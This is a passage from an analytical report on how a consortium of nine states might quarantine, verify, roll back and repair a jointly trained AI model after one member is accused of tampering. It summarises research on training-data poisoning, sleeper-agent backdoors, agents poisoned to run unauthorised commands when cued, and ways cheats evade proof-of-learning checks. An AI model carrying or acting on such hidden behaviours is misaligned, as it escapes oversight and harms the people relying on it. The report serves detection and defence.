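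The members are most likely to argue about M5. Locking it is worthwhile if its chance of inheriting the fault is above 10%, but a member persuaded by Nief and colleagues could put the chance below that. The members can test this by giving a copy of M3 a harmless preference, such as a liking for owls, repeating the recipe that produced M5, and checking whether the new model has the preference. If it fails to appear in 29 independent repetitions, they can be 95% confident that this recipe passes it on less than 10% of the time. That many repetitions may be feasible for a small model. The test is weaker evidence about M2's alleged bias, which might be passed on more easily than this preference.

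M1's zero holds only if the tampering happened when D says it did. If it happened earlier, M1 and everything made from it are also suspect.

### Quarantine as a way to stall the project

A member could allege tampering simply to halt the project, so it matters what happens when nobody can settle the allegation. When OpenAI's monitoring system raises one of its most serious alerts, the company expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That rule is sensible for a company whose alerts come from its own software, but in a tampering dispute, where the accused cannot disprove the charge, it would let any member stop the model permanently.

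Automatic expiry removes that power because the lock ends on a fixed date unless the members extend it. An accuser that wants more time has to persuade others. The term must be long enough for a thorough examination. OpenAI published its technical report 37 days after connecting its models with the break-in, and it did not have to negotiate for access to its own records. Ninety days would be a more realistic term for nine states than two weeks.

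If the lock ends on a fixed date, a guilty member could also delay its deposit until then. The members can prevent this by extending the lock by one day for each day that G is late with something it has agreed to provide. They would have to fix at the start the list of what G must provide, or D could prolong the lock by asking for more.

Renewal by vote guards against a lone accuser, but the seven states outside the dispute may vote to release the model because their services depend on it, whatever the auditors say. Barring D and G from the vote would not help, because D needs the support of four of those seven states whether the majority is five of nine or four of seven. A better remedy is to make renewal less disruptive for the voters by extending the lock only for legal and diplomatic work and allowing all other uses of the model to resume.

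The charge described earlier would discourage accusers from making frivolous complaints. Refunding it if the auditors find something would reward a member for planting evidence. Instead of paying money, the accuser, D, could be required to stop using the model and its descendants before anyone else did. A complaint would then cost a poor state no money, and a state that depended on the model would think twice before making one. However, a member with little use for the model could still stall the others while giving up almost nothing.

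The three safeguards work better at different stages than all at once. An urgent complaint should need neither money nor allies, so any member could order a 14-day lock. Extending it to 90 days would require three members and payment of a charge, and anything longer would require five members. One member using this right once a year to stall would keep the model idle for about 4% of the time. If all nine members did so in turn, the model would be idle for 126 days, more than a third of the year. The consortium would therefore need an annual limit, shared by all members, on locks that one member orders alone, with a vote required for any beyond it.

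The members should also bar a second lock on the same checkpoint unless the accuser has evidence that it did not have the first time. D could get around this by withholding some of its findings, so it should deposit all its evidence with the auditors, under seal, when it first complains.

Expiry should end only the ban on use. The sealed checkpoint, the logs and G's encrypted archive should stay where they are, because someone may develop a better detection method years later. D can also keep its own services from using the model after the others resume using it. That protects D's drafting, but not its position in a negotiation where the other side, or a mediator, relies on the same model.

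## Finding the last checkpoint all members accept

With M2 locked, the nine states need an earlier checkpoint to build on. The obvious candidate is M1, saved just before G's engineers took over. However, the file labelled M1 may not be the model the members trained together, and even if it is, somebody may have tampered with it before G's shift began. Good records can remove the first doubt, but the second is harder to remove because the members have to repeat part of the training to check whether the records are true.

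### What to record during training

Suppose that the engineers divide the run into 1,024 segments of equal cost and save a checkpoint after each. M1 is checkpoint 832 and M2 is checkpoint 1,024, so G's engineers ran the last 192 segments. Those segments account for about $0.2 billion of the $1.1 billion run. For each segment, the log should contain:

- the hash (the short fingerprint described earlier) of the checkpoint, covering the weights and the optimizer's state
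- the hashes of the training data, in the order the model saw it
- the code version and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each correction moves the weights
- the random seeds, the numbers from which a computer generates its apparently random choices
- the hash of the previous log entry.

The last item ties the entries together, so anyone who changes an old entry has to change every later one too. If all nine members sign each entry on the day it is made and keep their own copy of the log, G could rewrite its own copy but not the other eight. The log is small enough to store anywhere, but the checkpoints take up far more space. A trillion weights at four bytes each take up 4 terabytes, and a common type of optimizer state adds another 8, so all 1,024 files come to about 12 petabytes. The members could keep those in two or three places.

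An engineer who can choose seeds freely could try many and keep one that puts the data in a convenient order. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, compute the seed from hashes of the dataset, so changing a single bit of the data completely changes the order. The log must also cover the starting point. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, require a model that began from somebody else's weights to come with the record of how those weights were trained, and so on back to a random start. If the nine states began with a downloaded base model that has no such record, they have to take that model on trust.

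Nine signatures show that an entry existed on a certain day and that nobody has changed it since, but not that it is true. G's engineers could have logged one dataset and trained on another, and the only direct way to find out is to rerun the segment.

### Replaying part of the run

In Jia and colleagues' procedure, a verifier loads a recorded checkpoint, checks the recorded data against its hashes and repeats the training steps up to the next checkpoint. Hardware introduces small differences, so the result will rarely match exactly, and the verifier accepts it if it is within a set distance of the recorded weights. To save computing power, the verifier replays only the largest updates in each pass through the data, on the assumption that honest training makes small updates.

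A cheat can exploit both shortcuts, by keeping discrepancies within the permitted distance and by influencing which updates the verifier picks. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), who include most of the method's inventors, produced false records that passed the check with a fraction of the computation earlier attempts needed. They conclude that nobody can prove this kind of checking robust without a better theory of how training behaves. Their attacker makes up a record after obtaining a finished model. This would be difficult in a consortium that signs each entry as training proceeds, but the permitted distance would still be a problem.

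Choi and colleagues add a test that needs no retraining and so takes less compute. For a while, a model does unusually well on text it has just learned from. A checkpoint saved after segment 900 should therefore do better on that segment's data than the previous checkpoint does. A verifier who samples 1% of the data can run this test on every segment, and the test and the seed check together take about 1.3% as much compute as the training. The test detects invented checkpoints and data that the trainer claimed to use but skipped.

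The low-compute test doesn't expose data that the trainer used but never declared, because the verifier cannot test for text it has never seen. Choi and colleagues demonstrated this on a small model by secretly adding data to one of 18 training segments, either 50% more from the same source or 5% more from another. The test missed the added data, but the weights had moved suspiciously far in that segment, and replaying the segment confirmed the addition. A smaller addition might not show up this way, and Choi and colleagues state that the method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors.

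Members have to replay segments at random if they can't tell from the log which ones look suspicious. Replaying 5% of the 1,024 segments would cost about $55 million and give them a 5% chance of catching a single altered segment. If ten segments were altered, they would catch at least one about 40% of the time, and the chance would reach 95% only if about 60 were altered. Random replay therefore works well against a trainer that cuts corners throughout the run, but it would probably miss an insider who needs only a few examples.

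The nine states suspect G, so they can replay all 192 of its segments. Each segment starts from a saved checkpoint, so different members can replay different segments at the same time. This would cost $0.2 billion, the same as retraining that part of the model, but it could be much faster.

### Why the same training can give different weights

A computer rounds after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. If a machine keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. The graphics processors (GPUs) used to train large models split a long sum among thousands of parallel units, and different types of GPU combine the parts in different orders. According to *Hawkeye* (2026), even the same hardware can produce different results if it schedules the work differently, and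 these differences can build up over a training run until they change the model's weights and predictions.

Exact replay requires engineers to fix in advance the order in which the numbers in every sum are added. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a library that does this on different GPUs. With the library, training a Llama model with a billion weights took 67% longer on one type of GPU and 374% longer on another with less memory. That version of the library worked on only one GPU at a time.

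Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, extended the approach to a cluster of 48 GPUs and trained a model with 1.6 billion weights in about a month. They published all the pretraining data, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary processor or a consumer graphics card and should get the same result to the last bit. The training took roughly five times the computing time of an optimised run. On a single machine with eight GPUs, the factor was 6.8. It was lower on the full cluster partly because the slow network held back the ordinary software more, so a consortium with a faster network might need more than five times the computing time. At a factor of five, G's shift would have cost $1 billion instead of $0.2 billion, and the whole run $5.5 billion. Few members would agree to spend that much as a precaution against a dispute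 that may never arise.

Other work from 2026 looks for less demanding checks. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) records a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update and replays randomly chosen updates during training. On a model with two billion weights, this made training at most 19% slower. But the fast version depends on the trainer being unable to alter or imitate a program running on its own machines, which is reasonable to assume of a university laboratory but much riskier to assume of a state with an intelligence service. *OVIG* (2026) considers exact replay hard to deploy in optimised training and instead compares gradients, the corrections that training applies to the weights, while allowing for differences between machines that arise without tampering. *ReplayAudit* (2026) studies how records that the trainer seals in advance, such as a ranking of the updates by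 size, can help an auditor decide which parts of a fine-tuning run to replay.

The practical compromise may be for the nine states to agree on one type of GPU and use the deterministic mode that most training software offers, which repeats a result on the same machine with the same software. Not every member could then check G's work on whatever hardware it owns. The members would have to test beforehand that two of their sites can reproduce each other's results, and keep some of those machines working after newer ones arrive.

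### Two runs and a referee

Suppose Member H repeats the entire run with exact arithmetic and gets different weights from those in the log. Then either H or the original trainers departed from the agreed procedure. Arun and colleagues settle such disputes with refereed delegation, a technique from cryptography in which a referee with little computing power decides between two parties that have each done the whole calculation.

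The referee compares the two hashes for checkpoint 512. If they match, the runs diverged later, and the referee moves on to checkpoint 768. If they don't, the runs diverged earlier, and the referee tries checkpoint 256. Each comparison halves the number of segments left to search, so ten comparisons narrow 1,024 segments to one. The referee then replays that segment from the checkpoint on which both runs agree and sees which result is right.

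Arun and colleagues speed this up by having each party send a batch of hashes at once. Each party then repeats only the stretch of training where the hashes differ, saving more checkpoints along the way. With 20 checkpoints per round, each party repeats less than 6% of its run. Once the parties find the first training step on which they disagree, they search that step for the first mathematical operation that came out differently. The referee has to compute only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model.

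An honest party always wins under this procedure, no matter how many dishonest ones it faces. This protects G, because D could not convict it with a falsified second run. If every party cheats, though, the referee accepts a false result. Nine rival states are unlikely to conspire, but several might rent machines from the same data centre and suffer the same interference.

The referee's work is cheap only because the parties have already paid for two complete runs, which cost $2.2 billion at ordinary prices. If all members trust M1, the second run can start there. It then covers 192 segments and costs $0.2 billion, and eight comparisons are enough. This run also gives H a replacement for M2 made without any of G's machines, so the members are mainly paying for a retrained model, and the comparison with G's log adds almost nothing to the cost. A mismatch would show that G's segment did not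 follow the declared procedure, but it would not prove tampering, because a faulty processor or an unlogged restart could have the same effect.

### Harmful data that everyone approved

All these methods detect departures from the declared procedure, so they would not flag slanted legal commentary that G had declared and the other members had approved. A replay would reproduce the bias and match the log bit for bit. Donaghy and colleagues note that auditing their own model does not remove its biases, although it can show which data they could have come from.

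That is still useful to the nine states. Suppose they put the chance of tampering at 20%, split evenly between undeclared changes and harmful material in the declared data. If an exact replay of G's whole shift matches, it rules out undeclared changes, and the probability of tampering falls to 0.1 / 0.9, or about 11%. This is well above the 2% threshold for acting on the model, so M2 should stay locked, but the members can now concentrate on the data that the log lists for those 192 segments. They can have people from several states read what it says about the sea boundary.

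They can do this only if G lets them see the data. Under Jia and colleagues' scheme, a trainer can publish hashes of a private dataset and reveal only the parts that a verifier asks to replay. Replaying a random 5% of segments exposes about 5% of the data if the model sees each text once, or about 14% if the model makes three passes and the verifier samples each pass separately. In a dispute about G's entire shift, though, G would have to reveal all the data it used during that shift. Choi and colleagues suggest running the check on an isolated cluster that both sides trust. Cryptographic proofs could in principle let G avoid disclosing any data, but Arun and colleagues estimate that they require at least 10,000 times as much computation as the calculation itself.

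Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from ratings of its own answers, poses a different problem because the model generates its training data during training. Nobody knows the data in advance, so Choi and colleagues exclude such training from their method. The members would have to log each answer and rating as it arises. If a human rater was biased, a replay would again show only that the engineers had used the ratings correctly.

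### How far back to go when a person is the problem

Replay examines one segment at a time. If the members lose all trust in G's engineers, they may want to discard everything those engineers worked on, including segments in which nobody has found a fault. Software distributors faced this choice in March 2024 over XZ Utils, a compression program found on most Linux systems. In *xz backdoor*, the original maintainer, Lasse Collin (writing as Larhzu), states that versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained a backdoor and that another maintainer, known as Jia Tan, had created and signed both releases. Jia Tan had contributed to the project for years, so earlier versions contained his work too.

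The Linux distribution Debian returned to version 5.4.5 on 28 March. In Debian's *consider downgrading xz-utils further*, a member of its security team calls this an emergency stop-gap and points out that nobody yet knew exactly what the backdoor did or whether earlier versions contained other parts of it. The distributors had several versions to choose from:

- 5.4.5, which Debian chose. FreeBSD did too, as a commit message in *Backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to SSH server compromise* records, although the backdoor did not affect it.
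- 5.4.2, to which the Linux distribution Gentoo returned.
- 5.3.1, which a Debian bug report proposed in order to get rid of Jia Tan's changes. The report, which *xz 5 6 x are backdoored and present in many systems* (2024) quotes, warns that Debian would have to reapply later security fixes and that the change would break at least three packages, including the one that installs Debian's software.
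- 5.2.5, which contains nothing from Jia Tan's account, according to a comment under *PSA*, a notice on the forum of the Julia programming language.

Debian went no further back than 5.4.5. Meanwhile, Collin reviewed Jia Tan's changes one at a time. He had reason to look beyond the backdoor, since Velvindron (2024) reported on a security mailing list that the same account had also disabled a protective feature of the program. The review also cleared work that had looked suspicious, including one change that some observers distrusted because of its time zone. Collin's notes, published by Tukaani, explain that Jia Tan had entered that change under Collin's name by agreement. On 29 May, Collin published the finished notes and a clean version, 5.6.2. Debian adopted it on 15 June, after 79 days on 5.4.5.

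The distributors therefore reverted to a slightly earlier version at once, decided against going back further because that would have broken other software, and returned to the newest release series after somebody had reviewed it. The nine states could take the first two steps in much the same way, but the third would be far harder. Collin could read each change and remove the bad ones, whereas nobody can read G's contribution in a set of weights or remove segment 900 without repeating every segment after it. Each distributor could also choose its own version, while the consortium has to agree on one checkpoint to keep training a single model.

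### A rule for agreeing, and how to abuse it

Under a simple rule, each member names the latest checkpoint it would be willing to build on, and the consortium takes the earliest of the nine. A member that trusts checkpoint 832 should normally trust checkpoint 768 too, since later checkpoints inherit whatever was wrong with earlier ones. The earliest choice is therefore acceptable to everyone. A member that cares only about avoiding a tampered model has no reason to misstate its choice. Naming too early a checkpoint may waste sound training, and naming one that is too late may force the member to build on a model it distrusts.

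Suppose that the members make these choices:

| Member | Latest acceptable checkpoint | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| G | 1,024 | Denies that anyone tampered with the model |
| A, B, C, D, E and F | 832 | Last checkpoint before G's shift |
| H | 768 | Last checkpoint that H has verified by replay |
| I | 256 | None given |

Without member I, the accepted checkpoint would be 768. Member I's choice moves it to 256 and discards another 512 segments, which make up half the run and cost $0.55 billion. Member I might have secret information about an early break-in. It might also be building a rival model and want the others to lose time, or own the data centre and earn money for every hour of training. The rule gives the same result in each case because it depends only on members' choices, not their reasons.

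The consortium could instead take the second-earliest choice, which here would be 768. Member I could then no longer set everyone back on its own, although two members acting together still could. But not every member would have accepted that checkpoint. If member I really did have information about a break-in, it would have to build on a model it had good reason to reject.

It would work better for members to agree on checkpoints as training proceeds. After every 64 segments, each member could have 30 days to replay any segments it chose, and would then sign the latest checkpoint as acceptable. A member that later wanted to go back beyond the last checkpoint it had signed would need new evidence, such as a segment that fails a replay, just as it would for a second lock. If member I had signed checkpoint 768, it could not name 256 without explaining why, at least to the auditors. The signatures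 shouldn't be final, because a trusted colleague's history can become suspect overnight, as Jia Tan's did. A member might also refuse to sign anything just so that it could ask for an earlier checkpoint later. The consortium could require any member that won't sign to name the segments it doubts, so that the others can replay them while the machines and the people who ran them are still available.

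## Retraining from the accepted checkpoint

Suppose Member I withdraws its demand and the nine states agree to build on checkpoint 768, three quarters of the way through the run. Returning to an earlier checkpoint and discarding everything after it is called a rollback. Retraining the last quarter costs about $275 million. The new model will not build on anything G's engineers did during their shift, but it may still concede D's points if the cause lies in the training data or if whoever altered M2 is still at work.

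### The steps of a rerun

Once they have a restart point, the members review the data for the 256 segments they will repeat. They can have readers from several states recheck it, or replace it with text from other sources. Replacement protects better against additions that readers would overlook, but it can create a new bias. If the members removed G's legal commentary and kept D's, the new model would probably favour D, and G would have a complaint of its own. The members should therefore agree beforehand how much commentary on the boundary each side may contribute.

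Next they change who has access, with the same rule for everyone, because excluding only G's engineers would be a member measure and might miss the culprit. Engineers from two states, drawn by lot, could run each segment together with new passwords and keys, and nobody could change data or code alone.

The engineers then train the model and sign each log entry as before. Afterwards they have to rebuild the legal drafting assistant and the other locked descendants, and the $275 million does not cover that work.

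Finally, D gives the new model its questionnaire. M2 conceded the point in 38 more answers about the boundary with G than about other boundaries. If the new model concedes in 30 answers about the boundary with G and 24 about the others, the gap has shrunk to 6. Random variation in the answers alone would produce a change that large about once in 400 tries. D should also ask new questions that it has kept sealed, since the old ones may have leaked. Two honest training runs can differ on a topic just because the data came in a different order, so engineers need a few smaller repeat runs to learn how much variation is normal.

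A smaller gap would suggest that something the members changed had reduced it. If they changed the data, the code and the staff all at once, they could not tell which change was responsible. They also would not know whether anyone had tilted M2 on purpose, because the volume of G's commentary alone may have tilted it. If the gap stays at 38, the cause probably lies before checkpoint 768 or in data that both runs used.

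### How far back to restart

An early restart point costs more training, and a late one is more likely to contain the fault. Let *f* be the fraction of the run that the members keep, *K* the cost of the whole run and *L*, as before, the loss from a tampered model. If the repeated part is clean, the expected cost of restarting at *f* is

(1 − *f*)*K* + P(tampering before *f*) × *L*.

Suppose *K* is $1.1 billion, *L* is $10 billion and the chance of tampering is 20%. If the members have no idea when tampering might have happened, they should treat it as equally likely at every point in the run. The probability of tampering before *f* is then 0.2*f*, and the expected cost in billions is 1.1 + 0.9*f*. Because this is a straight line, the cheapest choice is always at one end, which here is a full restart at $1.1 billion. Going back halfway costs $1.55 billion, because the members pay for half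 a run and keep half the risk. If the chance of tampering were below the 11% threshold for a fresh start, the expected cost would fall as *f* rises, and the members should carry on with M2.

Good logs can make a partial restart the best choice. Suppose that, based on the logs, 80% of the suspicion falls on the last quarter of the run and the rest is spread evenly over the first three quarters. The chance that somebody tampered before checkpoint 768 is then only 4%.

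| Restart from | Retraining cost | Expected total, suspicion spread evenly | Expected total, 80% of suspicion in the last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The beginning | $1.10 billion | $1.10 billion | $1.10 billion |
| Checkpoint 512 | $0.55 billion | $1.55 billion | $0.82 billion |
| Checkpoint 768 | $0.28 billion | $1.78 billion | $0.68 billion |
| Checkpoint 1,024 (carry on) | None | $2.00 billion | $2.00 billion |

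The formula also applies to smaller disagreements. Six members were willing to build on checkpoint 832, while H wanted 768. Repeating the 64 segments between them costs $69 million, so restarting from 768 is worthwhile if there is more than a 0.7% chance that the tampering happened during those segments.

*K* is uncertain. Abecassis and colleagues started from an estimate of $480 million for Grok 4, a 2025 model, and assumed that costs would keep growing 2.4-fold a year. They left out salaries and urged caution about the result. They also cited a forecast by the chief executive of Anthropic, an American AI company, that runs would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026. If a run cost $5 billion, restarting from checkpoint 768 would have an expected cost of $1.65 billion and still be better than carrying on. Above $6.4 billion, carrying on would be better unless the potential loss had also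 grown.

Delay adds to the cost. If the whole run takes six months, restarting from checkpoint 768 takes six weeks. If each month without the new model costs the members $50 million, the expected cost of that restart rises to $0.75 billion and the cost of a full restart rises to $1.4 billion. When suspicion is spread evenly, a full restart is cheaper than carrying on only if delay costs less than $150 million a month.

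The members could also fall behind other developers. Abecassis and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that some openly released models trailed the best closed ones by only three months in certain capabilities, although they put the general lag at more than six. After a six-month restart, the nine states might find that they could have downloaded a comparable model instead. Because the consortium wanted to stop depending on foreign models, a downloaded one would be a poor substitute, but its availability would make a full restart harder to defend at home.

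### Whether tampering survives later training

The formula counts the full loss for any tampering before the restart point, as if later training never removed it. Experiments since 2024 mostly support this assumption, but they used models far smaller than those the nine states would train.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues gave models hidden behaviours after pretraining and found that these could survive later safety training, but this left open whether tampering during pretraining would last as long. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 7 billion weights on text of which 0.1% had been altered, then gave them clean post-training. Three of the four kinds of tampering still had a measurable effect, but the fourth, which was intended to make models comply with harmful requests, did not.

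One of the three attacks that survived made models favor one product over another or treat a false claim as true. It needed no cue, so it could affect anyone who asked about the subject. This is closer to D's allegation than a hidden response to a cue is, although a preference between two printer brands is much simpler than a slant in legal reasoning.

A large dataset does not necessarily protect a model from tampering. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 altered documents were enough to give models a simple hidden behaviour at every size from 600 million to 13 billion weights, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents were not enough. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data weakened a hidden behaviour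 slowly, and at different speeds in different runs. The study did not test whether such behaviours survive realistic post-training.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested this in agents, models that carry out commands on a computer. They altered at most 0.1% of the pretraining text and kept all three stages of post-training clean. They gave the agents 32 attempts at each test prompt and counted the prompts on which an agent ran an unauthorised command at least once. The share was 13.1% for the model with 0.6 billion weights, 51.9% for 1.7 billion and 92.7% for 4 billion. The result depended heavily on the cue. With a different one, the largest model's share was 10.5%.

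Ordinary testing would not have exposed these agents. Without the cue they almost never ran the command, and after pretraining the largest altered models averaged 58.5% on general ability tests, compared with 58.3% for a clean one. The nine states therefore can't treat equal test scores as a sign that M2 or its replacement is sound.

Hu and colleagues expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable, because the effect grew with every increase in size. They are extrapolating from models with up to 4 billion weights, and they tested only a fixed response. If later training removed early tampering half the time, the expected cost of restarting from checkpoint 768 would fall from $0.68 billion to $0.48 billion, and the case for going all the way back would be weaker still.

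### Why a rerun can bring the fault back

A rerun discards the old weights, but it may repeat whatever made them faulty. If the logged data includes the altered documents and the members reuse it, the new model learns from them just as M2 did. The same can happen if the members find most of the altered documents but miss the rest.

Retraining can leave a fault in place if some of the manipulated data remains. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) manipulated 1% of the images used to train image classifiers, removed the ones a developer was assumed to have identified, and retrained from scratch on the rest. The new classifier still had the fault even when they had removed 80% of the manipulated images. For this reason, *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) and *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) both caution against assuming that a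 retrained model is clean.

Language models may behave similarly. If somebody added 1,000 altered documents and the members found 80% of them, 200 would remain. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 100 altered documents had no effect but 250 did, so 200 falls between the two. If somebody added 2,000, the same detection rate would leave 400, and the fault could well return.

Let *r* be the chance that the rerun reproduces tampering from the repeated part of the original run. This risk adds *r* × P(tampering after *f*) × *L* to the expected cost. If *r* is 50%, restarting from checkpoint 768 has an expected cost of $1.48 billion instead of $0.68 billion, and a full restart costs $2.1 billion, which is more than continuing with the suspect model. Reducing *r* from 50% to 10% would save $0.64 billion at checkpoint 768, over twice the cost of the retraining. The members therefore have good reason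 to spend time and money on the data and the access rules before they start retraining.

The members could begin by training a small model on the suspect data and testing it on D's questions. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that a fault in the data can appear in a small model as readily as in a large one. But the effect was much weaker in Hu and colleagues' smaller models, and a small model may not be good enough at maritime law to show a bias about it. The members would learn something with little compute if the small model had D's gap, but they would still need to read the data if it didn't.

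### Repairing the model without retraining

The members could instead try to repair M2, which would take days and perhaps 1% of the computing power of a full run. Ordinary further training is unlikely to be enough. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that tendencies models acquire from pretraining text persist through post-training, and that they stayed at about the same level when researchers then trained the models further on multiple-choice questions and Python code.

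Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried a more deliberate repair on an agent with 8 billion weights. The repairers did not know the hidden behaviour or its trigger. They trained a second, known hidden behaviour into the model and then trained it out, hoping to remove the unknown one too. Across 115 experiments, the first step alone erased about 56% of the unknown behaviours. In some of the other cases, the old trigger now set off the new behaviour. After the second step, the unknown behaviour appeared in fewer than 5% of tests in 35 of 40 runs.

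If that success rate of 87.5% held for M2, and the repair cost $10 million, the chance that the model was still altered would fall from 20% to 2.5%. The expected cost would be $0.26 billion, compared with $0.68 billion for a rerun from checkpoint 768. Repair has a lower expected cost than the rerun if it works more than about 67% of the time. The members could also rerun the last quarter and then repair the new model, which has the lowest expected cost of the three options if the repair's success rate is below about 83%.

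These figures probably overstate how well the repair would work here. Huang and colleagues introduced the hidden behaviours by fine-tuning, whereas G's engineers worked on the main run, and behaviours from that stage may be harder to remove. An insider with eight months and a state's resources could also have planted more than one behaviour, and the repair was less reliable against several at once. The first step then removed only 36% of them, although the second removed most of the rest.

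Another approach is unlearning, adjusting a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. It began as a way to honour people's requests to delete their personal information. In those cases the developer knows exactly which records to remove, but the nine states only suspect G's contributions. They could ask engineers to unlearn all the contested commentary, but this might also remove accurate knowledge of G's law.

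Results for machine unlearning have so far been discouraging. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk et al., 2025) concludes that current unlearning methods offer limited benefit over retraining and can give a false sense of confidence. *MUBox* (2025) found that their success varied widely with the kind of tampering, even when the developer knew all the affected data.

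One of the methods Goel and colleagues tested removed a hidden response from image classifiers when they had identified only a tenth of the manipulated images. Retraining could not remove it even when they had identified 80%. But the method failed completely against systematic mislabelling and made the classifiers less accurate overall. Schoepf and Foster's improved version reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

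Requests to remove data also need checking. *Hidden Poison* showed, again with image classifiers, that a contributor can use such a request to cause new damage. If D or G asks the consortium to delete a batch of documents, the other members should check how the deletion affects the model.

### Why a repair may not end the dispute

Nobody in the consortium knows what the alleged hidden behaviour is, so they cannot test whether the repair has removed it. D can repeat its questionnaire, but a repair might correct the answers to those questions and leave the behaviour intact elsewhere. G cannot show that nothing needed repair.

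Inspecting the model's internals may make the dispute worse. Huang and colleagues found that a repaired model responded normally to the old cue but still showed traces of it in its intermediate computations. D could call such traces proof that the fault is dormant, while G could call them harmless leftovers or deny that they have anything to do with tampering. Comparing the repaired model with a retrained one may not help, because *The Unseen Threat* (2026) found that unlearned and retrained models can remain distinguishable even when all the data was clean.

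The auditors can at least measure how often the repair works by testing it on behaviours that colleagues have planted in copies of M2, as they do to measure their own detection rate. The members may still disagree about how far that rate applies to behaviours planted by a foreign intelligence service. If D thinks the repair works half the time and Member A thinks it works nine times in ten, a 20% suspicion falls to 10% for D but to 2% for A.

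A rerun gives the members better evidence than repairing M2 would, because they can check how the model was made as well as how it behaves. D's engineers may have run some of the segments, and D will have signed the log. A repaired M2 would still derive from the checkpoint that D distrusts. The rerun does not rule out tampering before checkpoint 768 or a fault in approved data, but it answers D's specific complaint about G's shift.

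### When a modest repair is enough

Many of the model's users have little reason to wait for a rerun. Suppose a biased or faulty weather translation service could cost the nine states at most $50 million. A 20% chance of tampering then means an expected loss of up to $10 million. A $2 million repair that works only half the time would reduce that to $7 million, including the cost of the repair. Retraining the last quarter of the run would cost more than five times the largest possible loss, so it would not be worth doing for this service alone even if tampering were certain.

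The disagreement between D and A about the repair hardly matters for such uses, because the repair saves money at D's 50% and saves more at A's 90%. The members can release a repaired copy of M2 for translation and similar work, keep the original in quarantine and leave the question of guilt open.

They should judge the stakes by what a service can do as well as by its subject. A translator that only returns text can do limited harm, but the same model could do far more with permission to run commands on a ministry's network. Hu and colleagues, whose agents kept an unauthorised command through all their clean training, recommend giving agents only the permissions they need and checking risky actions before they run. These precautions work even if the repair failed, though they will not catch a slanted sentence in a legal memorandum.

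D still needs a model it can trust for its negotiations, and the other members may lose interest in paying for one once their own services are running again. Under the charge described earlier, D would owe half of the $275 million rerun, or about $138 million, because it claimed half the loss. If D cannot raise that, the other members could lend it the money or accept data and staff time instead. Otherwise D would have to keep using an older model for its diplomatic work.

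## Restricting, suspending and expelling a member by stages

A rerun may give the nine states a sound model, but whoever altered M2 could still have access to the new one. The members could expel G, but in the earlier example the probability of its guilt was 10% and expulsion broke even at 75%. Milder restrictions do less harm to an innocent member, so they break even at a lower probability. The members can start with one and go further only if the evidence against G gets stronger.

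### Why penalties should start small

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that share a resource, such as a pasture or an irrigation system. In 1990, she listed eight design principles shared by the long-lasting ones, and the fifth was graduated sanctions. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* restates the principle: people who break the rules are likely to receive penalties that depend on the offence's seriousness and context.

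The historical evidence for this principle is mixed. *Taking sanctioning seriously* (De Moor, Farjam and colleagues, 2021) examined the written rules of 24 commons in what are now the Netherlands, England and Spain. Graduated sanctions mattered less than Ostrom's list suggests, and commoners used them mainly against immediate threats to the resource. Commons that could govern themselves used fewer sanctions of any kind. However, the archives don't record informal penalties, and the researchers chose only commons with at least 180 years of records, so the sample leaves out those that failed early. De Moor and colleagues add that Ostrom cared less about the penalty itself than about early penalties being forgiving.

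Ostrom's penalties rise with the number or seriousness of offences. This suits a village where neighbours can see when someone grazes too many sheep, but nobody in the consortium knows whether G committed an offence. Restrictions on G should therefore tighten mainly as the evidence gets stronger.

The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter showed in 1984 why even an honest group may have to impose penalties. In their model, the firms in a cartel agree to limit output to keep the price high. No firm can see what the others produce, so a low price could result from either cheating or weak demand. The firms therefore set a trigger price, and if the market price drops below it, they start a price war by all producing more for a fixed period before returning to the agreed limits. This threat makes cheating unprofitable, so every firm keeps to its limit and only weak demand sets off price wars.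 The firms know that nobody cheated, but they must still carry out the threat, because cheating would become profitable if they excused every low price.

The nine states should likewise expect some of their penalties to fall on innocent members, which is a reason to give each penalty a fixed end. But the states have to decide whom to restrict, while firms can start a price war without identifying a culprit because it hurts them all equally.

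People seem to become more lenient when they know mistakes happen. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people play a repeated game in pairs. In each round, a player could pay a small amount to give the partner a larger one, or refuse. After every round, the game continued with probability 7/8, so it lasted eight rounds on average. In the main version, a computer reversed each choice with probability 1/8, and the partner saw only the result. A player who gave up at the first refusal would have abandoned a fully cooperative partner in about 66% of eight-round games.

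Most players did not give up so quickly. When cooperation could benefit them, they cooperated in 63 to 77% of the rounds immediately after a partner's first refusal, compared with 13 to 42% in similar games without errors. The successful strategies tolerated a first refusal, and many of them resumed cooperating after a punishment. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records one repetition of the study, which succeeded.

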